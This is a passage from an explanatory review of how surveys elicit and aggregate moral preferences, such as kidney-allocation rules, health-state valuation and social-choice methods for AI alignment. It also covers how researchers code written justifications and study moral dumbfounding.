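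In the models that assumed the same preferences for everyone, the rankings had about four times as much noise as the yes-or-no answers. Forcing the two noise scales to be equal made the fit much worse, even when Siikamaki used only the top-ranked programme.

Boyle, Holmes and colleagues (2001) ran a similar test in *A Comparison of Conjoint Analysis Response Formats*, asking different groups to rate options, rank them or choose one. They recoded the ratings as rankings and choices, and the rankings as choices, then checked whether the results matched those from people who had answered in those formats directly. They could not establish that the three formats agreed. People also gave many tied ratings.

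These surveys show that a researcher should both report how large a disagreement her test could have detected and directly compare the estimates from each format. None of the surveys asked what is morally right, so they don't show how often the formats would fail on moral questions.

### Combining matching and choices in England

Feng, Devlin and colleagues (2017), in *New methods for modelling EQ‐5D‐5L value sets*, combined two formats to estimate how bad the English public considers different health problems. These estimates inform decisions about which treatments are worth paying for. In interviews, 996 adults each completed seven pairwise choices and ten matching tasks, which asked, for example, how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in a particular state of ill health.

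Choices show which of two health states people consider worse, but they place the states on a scale without fixed units. Matching places states on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0. Feng and colleagues assumed that the same values lie behind both formats, so the weights from one should be proportional to the weights from the other. Their simplest model gives each kind of problem a single weight.

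| Problem | Matching | Choice | Choice ÷ matching | Joint estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 0.055 | 0.332 | 6.0 | 0.061 |
| Self-care | 0.043 | 0.238 | 5.5 | 0.044 |
| Usual activities | 0.050 | 0.201 | 4.0 | 0.043 |
| Pain or discomfort | 0.081 | 0.412 | 5.1 | 0.080 |
| Anxiety or depression | 0.077 | 0.389 | 5.1 | 0.077 |

If the two formats reflected exactly the same values, the ratio would vary between rows only through random error. It is close to 5 for pain and anxiety, but people gave mobility relatively more weight when choosing and usual activities relatively more when matching. In both cases, the joint estimates fall on the side that the choices suggest. The weights are uncertain enough that chance could explain much of this variation.

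The team's measure of fit, which penalises extra parameters and is better when lower, also gives no strong reason to reject shared values. For the simplest model, the joint version scored 64,655, while the separate versions totalled 64,666. For the most detailed model, the separate versions did slightly better, at 64,354 against 64,359. The formats therefore seem to agree well enough for a joint estimate to be useful, although there may be small differences in the detailed results.

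Matching answers at the limits of the scale are also a problem, because they may not mean that two options are equally good. The task could not record a value below −1, so a person who gave −1 might have wanted to go lower. Another 150 people gave zero to several states, usually including the worst one, and gave no state a negative value. Feng and colleagues suspected that these people didn't want to call any state worse than being dead, and therefore treated their zeros as "zero or lower". They made similar adjustments at −1 and 1. Together, these adjustments lowered the value of the worst health state from −0.110 to −0.285.

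When someone who rejects a trade-off gives an enormous number in a moral survey, researchers could likewise treat it as a lower limit rather than an exact match, though there may be no number that is enough for that person.

A joint model also needs options that connect the datasets. Cattelan points out that researchers can't link two sets of pairwise comparisons unless the sets share at least one option. If one survey compares A with B and another compares C with D, the answers don't show whether A is better than C. Separate ratings can connect the two pairs, as long as people use the scale the same way in both surveys.

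### When the formats don't share the same values

If the test fails, the researcher needs different values for each format:

v(x in format f) = v(x) + d(x in format f)

The extra term d is the effect of the format on that option. Contingent weighting is a version of this model in which the task changes how much weight each attribute gets. Researchers can also report each dataset separately instead of producing a common estimate. *Incorporating end-users' voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* reports choices from South Africa and Zimbabwe separately because they failed the Swait-Louviere test. The failure also ruled out testing for a difference in noise, because noise can be compared only if the datasets share the same values.

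Reporting separate results makes sense for two countries, whose people may want different things. It is less satisfying when the same population appears to hold different views depending on the format, because a hospital can follow only one rule for allocating kidneys.

We can't tell from the data which format is right. In the third invented result, A is 0.5 above B in the choices and 0.5 below B in the ratings. The choices may be accurate and the ratings biased towards B by 1. The ratings may instead be accurate and the choices biased towards A by 1. Or people may value the rules equally, with the choices biased towards A by 0.5 and the ratings towards B by 0.5. All three explanations predict the same answers, so a larger survey with the same questions couldn't distinguish between them.

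Evidence about how a format affects people can help a researcher decide how much to trust their answers. For example, if an experiment found strong anchoring in answers to matching tasks, she would have a reason to trust those answers less. She could also show people their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by, though this adds another format with its own effects.

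## Which formats show how moral views are spread across a population?

A survey can show how moral views are spread across a population if it collects at least two answers from each person and records who gave them. A ranking does this automatically, because it answers several pairwise questions at once. If each person makes only one forced choice, very different populations can produce the same votes.

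In both of the 600-person towns described earlier, every pairwise vote on the kidney rules is tied. In the mixed town, 100 people hold each of the six possible orders, and in the divided town, 300 hold A, B, C and 300 hold C, B, A. If everyone answers two questions, "A or B?" and "B or C?", the combinations of answers differ between the towns.

| Answers from the same person | Mixed town | Divided town |
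|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C | 100 | 300 |
| B over A, C over B | 100 | 300 |
| B over A, B over C | 200 | 0 |
| A over B, C over B | 200 | 0 |

A third of the mixed town puts B above both other rules, while nobody in the divided town does. Each pairwise question still splits 300 to 300 in both towns, so a researcher can see the difference from these answers only if she knows which ones came from the same person. Asking each person to pick the best of the three rules would also reveal it.

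With three rules, A, B and C, a researcher can recover the share of people who hold each order from two comparisons per person, provided that people answer without error and the researcher varies which two pairs they get. The answers to "A or B?" and "B or C?" show how many people hold each of the two orders with B in the middle. The other two combinations of pairs do the same for the orders with A or C in the middle.

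With four rules, this no longer works. There are 24 possible orders, and the researcher needs 23 numbers to find their shares, since the last share is whatever remains. The six pairs provide six numbers and the 15 ways of combining two pairs provide at most 15 more, so she has at most 21. She must either collect more answers from each person or make an assumption about how people decide.

### What a tied vote can mean

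People make errors, and some have no preference to report. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that a 50–50 result in a forced choice is consistent with three extreme situations or any mixture of them.

| Situation | Two different people disagree | One person contradicts herself | "Neither", if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly favour each option | 50% | 0% | 0% |
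| Nobody has a preference, and everyone tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Repeating the question reveals the firm split, and allowing "neither" reveals the lack of preference. A researcher needs both to tell all three situations apart. Saravanan and colleagues show that the lasting part of the disagreement is

2 × (how often two different people disagree − how often one person contradicts herself)

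For an evenly split question, the lasting disagreement ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose people are evenly split between two kidney patients and contradict themselves 20% of the time, which is about the rate for controversial pairs in the studies that repeated questions. The lasting disagreement is then 2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.6.

The formula assumes that only a person's lasting view links her two answers. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it, her view will look firmer than it is. The model also assumes that people without a preference are equally likely to pick either option when they have to choose. But in the surveys about driverless cars, people who would have preferred equal treatment seem to have mostly saved the women when forced to choose. If people break ties the same way every time, repeating the question will make them appear to have a firm preference, and only a "neither" answer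 would reveal the mistake.

### Recovering the whole distribution from two answers

The spread of views matters to a hospital that wants to avoid a rule half the public detests. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an option worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but multiplying people's utilities, a standard way to reward broad approval, favours the first, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

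A researcher can learn this spread from surprisingly few answers if people's views have a simple structure. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, assume that a person values an option by adding up its weighted features:

u(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d

The numbers x₁ to x_d describe the option, and the weights θ₁ to θ_d describe the person. Two more assumptions are that everyone's weights have the same overall length, so θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θ_d² = 1, and that the researcher can ask about any combination of differences between two options.

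Under these assumptions, one comparison per person identifies the population's average weights, and therefore the option with the highest average utility. The researcher gives each person a random pair, subtracts the rejected option's features from the chosen option's, and scales the difference to length 1. If one person compared many random pairs, the average of her scaled differences would point in the direction of her weights, because deviations to either side cancel. With two features, the average scaled difference across the population is 2/π, or about 0.64, times the average weights, so the researcher can divide by 0.64 to get the average weights.

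Asking each person for only one comparison doesn't show how moral views are spread across a population. Suppose people are asked which of two patients should get a kidney. In one population, everyone cares only about sickness. Half favour the sicker patient, and half favour the healthier one, who may live longer with the kidney. In another population, everyone cares only about age, and half favour the younger patient and half the older. Every possible comparison splits both populations 50–50, so their results look the same even though their views differ.

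Asking each person two questions distinguishes a population split over sickness from one split over age. Patient 1 is much sicker than patient 2 in both questions, but slightly younger in the first and slightly older in the second. Each person picks the same patient both times if the population is split over sickness, and switches if it is split over age.

Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the entire distribution of weights. One *graded* comparison, which also records whether a person strongly prefers the first option, is enough too, and this is true for almost any definition of "strongly". In the first question, half of those who care about sickness would strongly prefer patient 1, but nobody who cares only about age would, because the age difference is small. These results hold when answers are noisy, as long as the noise follows the same formula for everyone.

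Identifying a distribution is easier than estimating it from a survey of realistic size. The variances and correlations of the weights are manageable to estimate, since the number of people needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, d. Fourth moments, which reflect how common extreme weights are, are harder to estimate. The number of people that Ge and colleagues prove sufficient grows roughly as d² if each person answers four comparisons, but as d¹⁴ if each answers two. The true requirement may be lower, but a survey of a few hundred people is unlikely to recover the full distribution from two answers each.

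The theorem's assumptions are also hard for moral views to meet. A weighted sum of the raw features can't represent the thresholds and other nonlinear rules that came up in the kidney interviews. A researcher with three fixed kidney rules can't ask about every combination of differences, so the theorem doesn't apply in her case. It suits surveys about patients, because she can vary their features more freely.

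### When a strong minority loses the vote

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They prove that with one noisy comparison per person, no method can reliably find even the option with the highest average utility, however many people take part.

Suppose that 70% of people favour rule A by 1 unit of utility and 30% favour rule B by 4. If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, with a noise scale of 1, then

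- **A's share of the vote:** 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.517
- **Average utility of A minus that of B:** 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5

A wins about 52% of the votes, but B has the higher average utility. The vote share doesn't reflect this because a preference four times as strong doesn't have four times the effect. Someone who favours a rule by 1 picks it 73% of the time, and someone who favours it by 4 picks it 98% of the time. If everyone favoured A by 0.07, A would also win about 52% of the votes, but it would then have the higher average utility.

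Gölz and colleagues extend this to many options. A small minority gives one option a utility of 1 and the rest 0, while the majority gives that option 0 and the rest a tiny positive utility. With the right group sizes, every pairwise vote is tied, so nothing distinguishes the minority's favourite from the other options. A method that can't find it may lose a lot of average utility. With many options, the best one can be better than the chosen one by a factor of up to

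(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

where β measures how decisively people choose. At β = 1 the factor is only 1.08. At β = 5, where people pick the best possible option over the worst 99.3% of the time, it is 2.5.

The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. A minority with strong preferences can lose a vote in Ge's model too. Suppose 70% of people give sickness a weight of 0.2 and waiting time a weight of 0.98, while 30% give sickness a weight of −1 and ignore waiting time. If two patients differ only in sickness, the sicker one wins 70% of the votes when people answer without error. But the average weight on sickness is 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 1 = −0.16, so the healthier patient has the higher average utility.

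The researcher would discover this from other pairs. Everyone's weight vector has the same length, so people who care a great deal about waiting time must care little about sickness, and the researcher can identify them from their answers about waiting time. In Gölz's model, a person can feel strongly about everything or about nothing, so the researcher can't infer how much she cares about these two options from her answers about others.

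### How many repeated answers are enough?

Asking each person the same question several times helps show how strong their preference is, because someone who favours B by 4 will pick it almost every time, while someone who favours A by 1 will sometimes pick B. In the example, 29% of people would change their answer if asked twice. If everyone favoured A by 0.07, half would.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, prove that the number of repeats per person needed to rank options by average utility grows in proportion to log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility that the researcher wants to detect. Each halving of Δ therefore adds a fixed number of repeats.

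An obvious method does much worse. It estimates each person's utility difference from her answers, caps it at the largest difference considered possible, and averages the results. The cap cuts off overestimates for people with very strong preferences but leaves the underestimates, so the average is biased towards zero. Removing this bias through repetition alone takes a number of repeats proportional to 1/Δ², so halving the gap Δ quadruples the number.

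One of the better methods scores each person with sums of fractions. If she picks A in w of d repeats, and the noise scale is 1, her score is

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/w) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − w))

where an empty sum counts as zero. With five repeats, someone who always picks A scores 2.28, someone who picks it four times scores 1.08, and someone who picks it three times scores 0.33. People who mostly pick B get the same scores with a minus sign.

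In the 70–30 example, this method still puts A ahead with four or fewer repeats, even if millions of people take part. With five, the average score falls just below zero, which puts B ahead. With ten, it is −0.13, which has the correct sign but is still well short of the true −0.5. Boerstler's team asked the same kidney questions up to 20 times, so ten repeats are possible, though many participants dropped out.

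Aiyer and Shao also describe a method that needs fewer answers on average. It randomly varies how many times each person answers and gives more weight to later answers. In their simulations, it used an average of between 1 and 2.24 answers per person, although a few people had to answer many more times.

All of these methods treat repeated answers as independent, which is doubtful when people remember the question. They also raise a moral problem, because the option with the highest average utility can lose every pairwise vote, as it can in the constructions that Gölz and colleagues use. A hospital that adopted that option would have to tell the majority that their preferences counted for less because they were weaker.

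### Models that let people differ

Researchers who have several answers from each person can estimate a preference distribution directly. A *mixed logit* does this by assuming that people's weights vary according to a bell curve, with an average and a spread for each feature. For given weights, a person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The model then calculates

P(all of Ana's answers) = the average, over all possible weights, of P(answer 1) × P(answer 2) × …

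Multiplying the probabilities of each person's answers before averaging over possible weights keeps that person's answers together. If Ana always favours young patients and Ben always favours old ones, the model can attribute this to a wide spread of weights on age. A single pooled score would treat their disagreement as noise.

*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* applied this idea to survey answers from 289 people, who had compared every pair of eight invented patients. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problems. Pooling the answers had given the young, healthy, light drinker a score of 1 and an otherwise identical heavy drinker 0.103. These scores imply that people would choose the heavy drinker over the light drinker about 9% of the time. But a matching algorithm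 that uses the scores as fixed priorities favours the light drinker every time the two compete for a kidney.

The new method fitted a distribution of weights for age, drinking and cancer. Whenever a patient and a willing donor entered a simulated kidney exchange, the algorithm drew weights at random from this distribution and used them to score the patients who could receive that donor's kidney. The study compared the algorithms by the recipient's rank under those weights, from 1 (best) to 8. In 50 five-year simulations, the median rank was 3.24 with varied weights, 3.66 with the pooled scores and 4.06 when all patients had equal priority. Each algorithm matched about 62% of patients with a kidney.

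This comparison favours the new algorithm because it judges the algorithm by the same random weights the algorithm used to choose the matches. The result shows that the algorithm does what it was designed to do, but not that the fitted distribution describes the public. The method also makes a patient's priority depend partly on a random draw. Some people would consider this a fair way to give minority views influence, but others would object that it could treat two identical patients differently.

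Assuming a bell curve is a further limitation, because it can make two opposed camps look like a mostly moderate population. Suppose half the population gives youth a weight of +2 and half gives it −2. A bell curve with the same average and spread would put 38% of people between −1 and +1, where there is nobody.

*Mixture models* avoid this by dividing the population into groups, each with its own values:

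P(ranking) = share of group 1 × P(ranking in group 1) + share of group 2 × P(ranking in group 2) + …

Francis and colleagues fitted such a model to 12,216 Europeans' rankings of six sources of scientific information. Television ranked highest overall, with 60.3% of people putting it first or second. But in the model, about 18% of respondents belonged to a group that mostly put scientific magazines and education at the top. The largest group, 29%, preferred television and then radio.

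Groups like these may not reflect real divisions in the population. When the model included age and sex, six groups scored best on the team's measure of fit, but only narrowly ahead of five or seven. Without them, seven scored best. The estimates can also depend on where the computer starts its search, so the team tried 50 starting points for each model.

People can appear to form a group because of how they fill in a form. The most common ranking, given by 526 people, matched the order in which the question listed the sources, and the second most common differed only in the order of the last two. If all rankings had been equally popular, about 17 people would have given each one. Television and radio came first on the list, so some of the 526 may have copied the printed order. In a moral survey, randomising the order of the rules for each person would prevent such copying from creating a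 false group.

### When rankings can't identify the groups

Gölz and colleagues point out that researchers have long known that mixtures of ranking models aren't always identified. In the mixed town, for example, all six orders are equally common. This could mean that there are six groups with firm and different views, or a single group of people who value the rules equally and rank them at random. One ranking from each person isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, but a second ranking a week later could be, because people with firm views would mostly repeat their order.

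The divided town is easier to interpret. Half the people answer A, B, C and the other half answer C, B, A. No single set of values in the Plackett-Luce model could produce this split, so there must be at least two groups.

More groups require more data. A researcher who assumes three groups, each with its own Plackett-Luce values for the three rules, has to estimate two differences in value for each group and two group shares, or eight numbers in total. The shares of the six possible rankings provide only five independent numbers. Many different sets of groups would therefore fit equally well, even with unlimited respondents.

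Pairwise choices make this worse because each one contains less information. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes research showing that they can fail to separate groups with different preferences, and suggests using three-way answers instead. Similarly, Halpern and colleagues report that asking people to pick the best of three options identifies nearly everything about the distribution of preferences, under suitable assumptions.

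### What ratings add, and what they assume

Ratings can show how strongly people feel without many repeated questions. In the 70–30 example, the majority might rate A at 5 out of 7 and B at 4, while the minority rates A at 2 and B at 6. B would then have the higher average, but whether it should win depends on what the researcher treats as equal between people.

| Method | What counts the same for everyone | Result |
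|---|---|---|
| Count each person's preferred rule | One vote | A wins, 70% to 30% |
| Average the ratings | One point on the scale | B wins, 4.6 to 4.1 |
| Rescale so that each person's preferred rule gets 1 and the other gets 0 | The gap between her two ratings | A wins, 0.7 to 0.3 |
| Infer utilities from repeated choices | The amount of noise | B wins by 0.5 |

Averaging the ratings assumes that a point means the same to both groups. If the minority uses more of the scale, its four-point gap may reflect no stronger feeling than the majority's one-point gap. Rescaling removes this difference in how the groups use the scale, but it also removes any real difference in how strongly they feel.

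Repeated choices have a similar weakness, because they show the strength of a preference only relative to noise. If the minority favours B by only 1 but answers with a quarter of the noise, its choices look the same as if it favoured B by 4 with the full noise. But the average utility difference is then 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4 in A's favour, so A should win. Ge's model resolves this ambiguity by assuming that the weights have equal length.

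Combining formats would help somewhat in telling whether the minority cares more. If the minority gives extreme ratings and also chooses very consistently, a difference in scale use can't explain the choices, and a difference in noise can't easily explain the ratings. However, confident people might do both without caring more. Halpern and colleagues mention response time as another clue, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, but some people simply read faster. Matching could also help, since it expresses strength in a shared unit such as lives.

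Researchers can learn some things from ratings without comparing one person's points with another's. For example, they can count how many people rate A above B, B above A, or both the same. They can also count how many people find a rule unfair. That requires only that "unfair" means roughly the same to everyone, which is a weaker assumption than that the steps along the whole scale are equal.

A single round of ratings tends to exaggerate how far apart people are, because each person's ratings also vary randomly from one occasion to the next. If repeated ratings of a rule had a correlation of 0.66, like those of the dilemmas rated a week apart, about a third of their variance would be temporary. Removing it would reduce a standard deviation of 2 points to about 1.6, and part of the remaining spread would still come from people using the scale differently.

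## What do written justifications add to a choice or a score?

Written reasons can show why a person made a choice, which helps a researcher predict what she would choose in a different case. But someone has to interpret the text before any model can use it, and people sometimes can't explain their own judgments.

Suppose Ana and Ben each choose between a kidney patient who drinks heavily and one who has never drunk. Both choose the one who has never drunk, Ana because of the patients' past behavior and Ben because of their likely future health. Since their reasons differ, they would disagree about some other pairs of patients.

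| Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Ana's choice | Ben's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks heavily | Has never drunk | Patient 2, because patient 1 is to blame for the illness | Patient 2, because patient 1 would damage the new kidney |
| Drank heavily but stopped ten years ago, and would gain 15 years of life | Has never drunk, and would gain 12 years | Patient 2, for the same reason | Patient 1, who would benefit for longer |

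A researcher could discover this difference from choices alone, but only if she had listed past and present drinking as separate features. Keswani and colleagues heard both kinds of reason in their 20 interviews about kidney allocation. They also recorded two people who chose the same patient in one pair, one because the patient had waited longer and the other because the patient had a dependent. If that patient had waited less time than the alternative, the two would probably have disagreed.

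Participants cared about waiting time for several reasons. Some took a long wait as a sign of urgent need, some thought about the years of suffering on dialysis, and others thought it fair to serve people in turn. If a hospital could measure urgency directly, the first group might stop caring about waiting time, but those who cared about fairness would still want it considered.

Written justifications also let people object to what a survey asks. Most participants didn't want the patients' working hours to count, though every pair listed them. Almost all said without prompting that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should be irrelevant. A few worried that they were biased, for instance because being parents made them favour patients with dependents, and hoped that a computer would be more objective. But a system trained only on their choices would copy that bias.

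### Reasons that don't fit a weighted sum

In a weighted sum of features, a second dependent counts as much as the first, and the weight on dependents is the same for every patient. Keswani and colleagues found that people often reason differently. One participant thought it was terrible whether one child or two lost a parent, so they considered only whether a patient had any dependents. Others counted only young dependents. Another considered dependents only if the patients would gain a similar number of years of life.

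A researcher who knows about such conditions can build some of them into a model. For someone who cares about dependents only when they are young, a patient's value could be

v = w₁ × years of life gained + w₂ × has young dependents

where "has young dependents" is 1 if true and 0 if not. This is still a weighted sum, so the usual random-utility formulas apply. But different people need different features, and the researcher may not know which ones to include until people explain their reasoning.

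People's descriptions of how they decide aren't always evidence against a simple model. One participant reported giving waiting time more weight in a pair where the patients were otherwise similar. A model with fixed weights would also let waiting time decide that pair, because the other differences were small. Many participants said that weighing features best described their method, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much.

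The interviews are better evidence that these kinds of reasoning exist than of how common they are. Only 20 people took part, and two of the three pairs they discussed came from an earlier study in which people had often changed their answers. People may reason more simply about easier cases.

### How text becomes data

Researchers turn written answers into data in four steps:

1. They read some of the answers and write a *coding scheme*, a list of reasons with a definition of each.
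2. A person or a language model marks which reasons appear in each answer.
3. A second coder independently marks some of the same answers, and the researchers measure how well the two agree.
4. The researchers count how many people gave each reason, or use the codes in a model of people's choices.

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) coded 1,500 answers from the PRISM survey, which covered people from 75 countries. Respondents, all English-speaking online workers, wrote two to five sentences about how an AI language model should behave. Many of their wishes concern usefulness more than morality, but coding them raises the same problems.

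One researcher read all the answers and tried out codes on 400 of them. The team also asked a language model to develop a coding scheme as it processed the answers, but its codes became too broad or repetitive. They settled on a modified version of an existing list of human values. The researcher then recorded whether each answer requested a value, opposed it or was mixed. A language model coded all the answers too, and a second person coded 10% of them.

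The team measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for chance in the same way as the model-stability formula in the kidney studies. A kappa of 0 means that coders agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction matters most when a reason is rare. If two coders each marked a random 10% of answers as giving a particular reason, they would agree on 82% of the answers, mainly because neither had marked them.

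Agreement (kappa) was 0.49 between the two human coders and 0.55 between the first coder and the language model on the same sample. The first coder had seen the model's results before coding the full set, which may have raised their agreement with the model, so the higher kappa doesn't show that the model was a better coder than the second person.

Coding errors can also distort the estimated share of people who give a particular reason. Suppose 10% of answers mention fairness. A coder who recognises 80% of these, but wrongly marks 10% of the others as mentioning it, would report a share of 17% (0.8 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%). In the PRISM analysis, the language model applied codes more freely than the human coder, so its counts were generally higher.

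Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value exceeded 23%. But people meant different things by it. Some wanted the AI to present all sides, some wanted it to rely on experts, and others wanted it to state unpopular views. Of the 229 people who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to, 33% opposed it and 10% had mixed feelings. Many answers also contained conditions, such as avoiding abusive language unless a user asked for it, which people couldn't express by choosing between two replies.

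People didn't always choose what they had asked for. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the survey's conversations with language models and found factual claims in 12, nine of which contained errors. In two cases, the user had picked the reply with the most mistakes. These users may still have valued truth but not noticed the errors.

### Reasons that people leave out

A person who doesn't mention a reason hasn't necessarily rejected it. About half of the PRISM respondents didn't mention truthfulness, but nobody asked for an untruthful AI. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that people may take some features for granted, and that their answers reflect whatever is on their minds at the time.

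Counting how many people mention a view may reveal little about how many people hold it. Of the 1,500 respondents, 131 wanted AI to seem human, 76 opposed it, 22 had mixed feelings and 1,271 didn't mention the subject. Without an assumption about those 1,271, the share who wanted AI to seem human could be anywhere from 9% to 93%.

The problem is that a mention depends on two things:

share who mention a reason = share who hold it × share of those people who mention it

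If 24% of people mention fairness in their written justifications, perhaps 80% care about it and 30% of those mention it, or perhaps 30% care about it and 80% of those mention it. Researchers can't tell which is true by collecting more answers to the same question.

How many people mention a reason also depends on the survey. The PRISM question gave professional help and storytelling as examples of different contexts, and respondents often drew that same distinction. People may also give fewer reasons when their minds are occupied, according to *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2023). A tired respondent at the end of a long survey could therefore appear to have simpler views than she does.

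Researchers can reduce this problem by using written answers to find possible reasons and then asking everyone about each one. If a few people write that dependents should count only when they are young, researchers could ask all respondents in a follow-up question whether they agree.

### Combining reasons with choices

*Value-inference* methods use people's choices and stated reasons to estimate how each person ranks a set of values. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024), Liscio, Siebert and colleagues tested methods that Siebert and colleagues had proposed in 2022. They used a survey in which 1,376 people divided 100 points among six energy policies for a Dutch municipality. People could explain each choice, but only 876 explained any.

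The researchers first used all the participants' reasons to draw up a table of which values each policy served. They then scored each value for each person by adding up the points that person gave to policies serving it. Suppose a participant gives 60 points to having the municipality take the lead, which serves all five values in the study, and 40 to generating energy at a few large sites, which serves only cost-effectiveness and nature. She explains only the first choice, writing that somebody has to take charge, and a coder marks this as "leadership".

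| Value | Score from points alone | Score after using her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 40 |
| Nature and landscape | 100 | 40 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 60 | 60 |

Cost-effectiveness and nature scored higher than leadership, but she didn't mention them. The method therefore treats them as irrelevant to her first choice and subtracts the 60 points they got from it. This leaves the three values tied, and the method breaks the tie in favour of leadership, the only one she mentioned.

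This method treats unmentioned values as irrelevant, but inconsistently. It now ranks cooperation above cost-effectiveness, although the respondent mentioned neither. Stated reasons get priority because of a philosophical view that people who value something treat it as a reason when they deliberate, but a person can deliberate about five values and write down only one.

To test the methods, two evaluators read participants' choices and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. They agreed on only 45% of the 269 comparisons they both judged (kappa = 0.25). Where they agreed, the method that combined choices and reasons matched their judgment 2.64 times as often as the method that used choices alone.

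This is weak evidence that the combined method recovers people's real values. The evaluators had read the same explanations the method used, so it was likely to agree with the evaluators. The choice-only method was also a poor baseline, because its starting table linked cost-effectiveness to every policy and so ranked that value first, or joint first, for everyone. Using explanations alone worked about as well as combining them with choices.

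Participants could settle some of these doubts themselves. Liscio and colleagues suggest asking them to correct how their reasons were coded, starting with the people whose choices and reasons conflict most. In a simulation, starting with those people worked no better than picking people at random, though the corrections came from existing codes rather than from participants. Flanigan and Si would instead ask people to state their priorities first, and then use those priorities to interpret their choices.

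### Judgments that people can't justify

Even a perfectly coded explanation may not identify what influenced a judgment. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) asked website visitors about two ways of saving five people from a runaway train. Most (89%) said it was permissible to turn the train towards one person, but only 11% said the same about shoving a man in front of it.

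Researchers asked people who had accepted one act and rejected another to explain the difference. They counted an explanation as sufficient if it cited any factual difference between the cases, whether or not it seemed morally important. Even so, 70% of the explanations they analysed were insufficient. Some people said they had relied on a gut feeling. Others cited the number of lives in one case and a rule against killing in the other, without explaining why the rule didn't apply to both.

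The 70% figure excludes 267 of the 597 people, those who wrote nothing or added assumptions to the story, such as that a man's body couldn't stop a train. Such an assumption might have been the real reason for someone's judgment. If everyone excluded had based their judgment on one, only about 39% of the 597 would have lacked a sufficient reason.

People can explain some moral distinctions much better than others. In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) asked people to justify rating similar cases differently.

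| What people had judged worse | Sufficient explanations |
|---|---|
| Causing harm by acting, compared with failing to act | 81% |
| Causing harm through physical contact, compared with no contact | 60% |
| Causing harm as a means to a goal, compared with a side effect | 32% |

A researcher who counted written reasons would underestimate how much the difference between means and side effects influences people. Ratings of carefully matched cases show that influence better. Explanations are still useful for the physical-contact cases. People could often name contact as the difference but were reluctant to defend it as morally important, and a designer should know that before building contact into a rule.

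Psychologists call it *moral dumbfounding* when people maintain a moral judgment but can't give a reason for it. The best-known example comes from an unpublished 2000 study of 30 people by Haidt, Björklund and Murphy. It used a story about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, use contraception and suffer no harm. An interviewer challenged the reasons people gave for condemning the act. The share who found it acceptable rose only from 20% to 32%, and many of the others eventually said they just knew it was wrong.

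Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argue that these people did have reasons, but that the interviewer had ruled them out. They asked 24 students how believable it was that the act would have no bad consequences, and the average answer was 20 out of 100. They then interviewed 28 other students, of whom 21 condemned the act. After the interviewer insisted that it had caused no harm, 13 said they had no strong reason but still felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 still doubted that it would be harmless.

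Some of these students at first said only that the act was immoral. When the interviewer asked them to elaborate, they all appealed to a moral rule. A coder who saw only their first answers might have concluded that they had no reason, so a follow-up question can help more than a better coding scheme.

In a third study, Royzman and colleagues took account of people's beliefs about harm and their moral rules, and estimated the rate of dumbfounding at about zero. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reply in *Just wrong?* that these criteria had a false-exclusion rate of 50%. They still found some dumbfounding with criteria that had a false-exclusion rate below 10%. Earlier experiments in *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) had found dumbfounding rates of 16% and 20%, or 24% and 32% when the researchers also counted written answers that only declared the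 act wrong. Dumbfounding therefore seems to be real but less common than the first study suggested, and estimates of its rate depend heavily on what counts as a reason.

### Does asking for reasons change the judgment?

Asking people to explain themselves may change the view the researcher wants to measure. Two of Keswani's participants changed their minds about whether dependents should matter when the interviewer asked them why. Another had said working hours shouldn't count, but began to consider them as a sign of a patient's quality of life. The new views may be more considered, but a survey that asked only for choices might never have produced them.

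*Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes three experiments by Ng, Luke and Gawronski, with 165, 249 and 503 people. Some participants had to think about reasons for their answers to moral dilemmas, while others had to rely on their intuitions. In all three experiments, those who thought about reasons were more sensitive to moral norms, such as rules against causing harm. They were more sensitive to consequences in only one experiment.

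This counts against the idea that reflection generally makes people more utilitarian, which Hamblen's team proposed to explain matching answers. It doesn't show how much asking for reasons would change answers in an ordinary survey, because the groups Kara-Yakoubian describes all had instructions about how to think. The people told to trust their intuitions may have changed their usual approach as much as those told to look for reasons.

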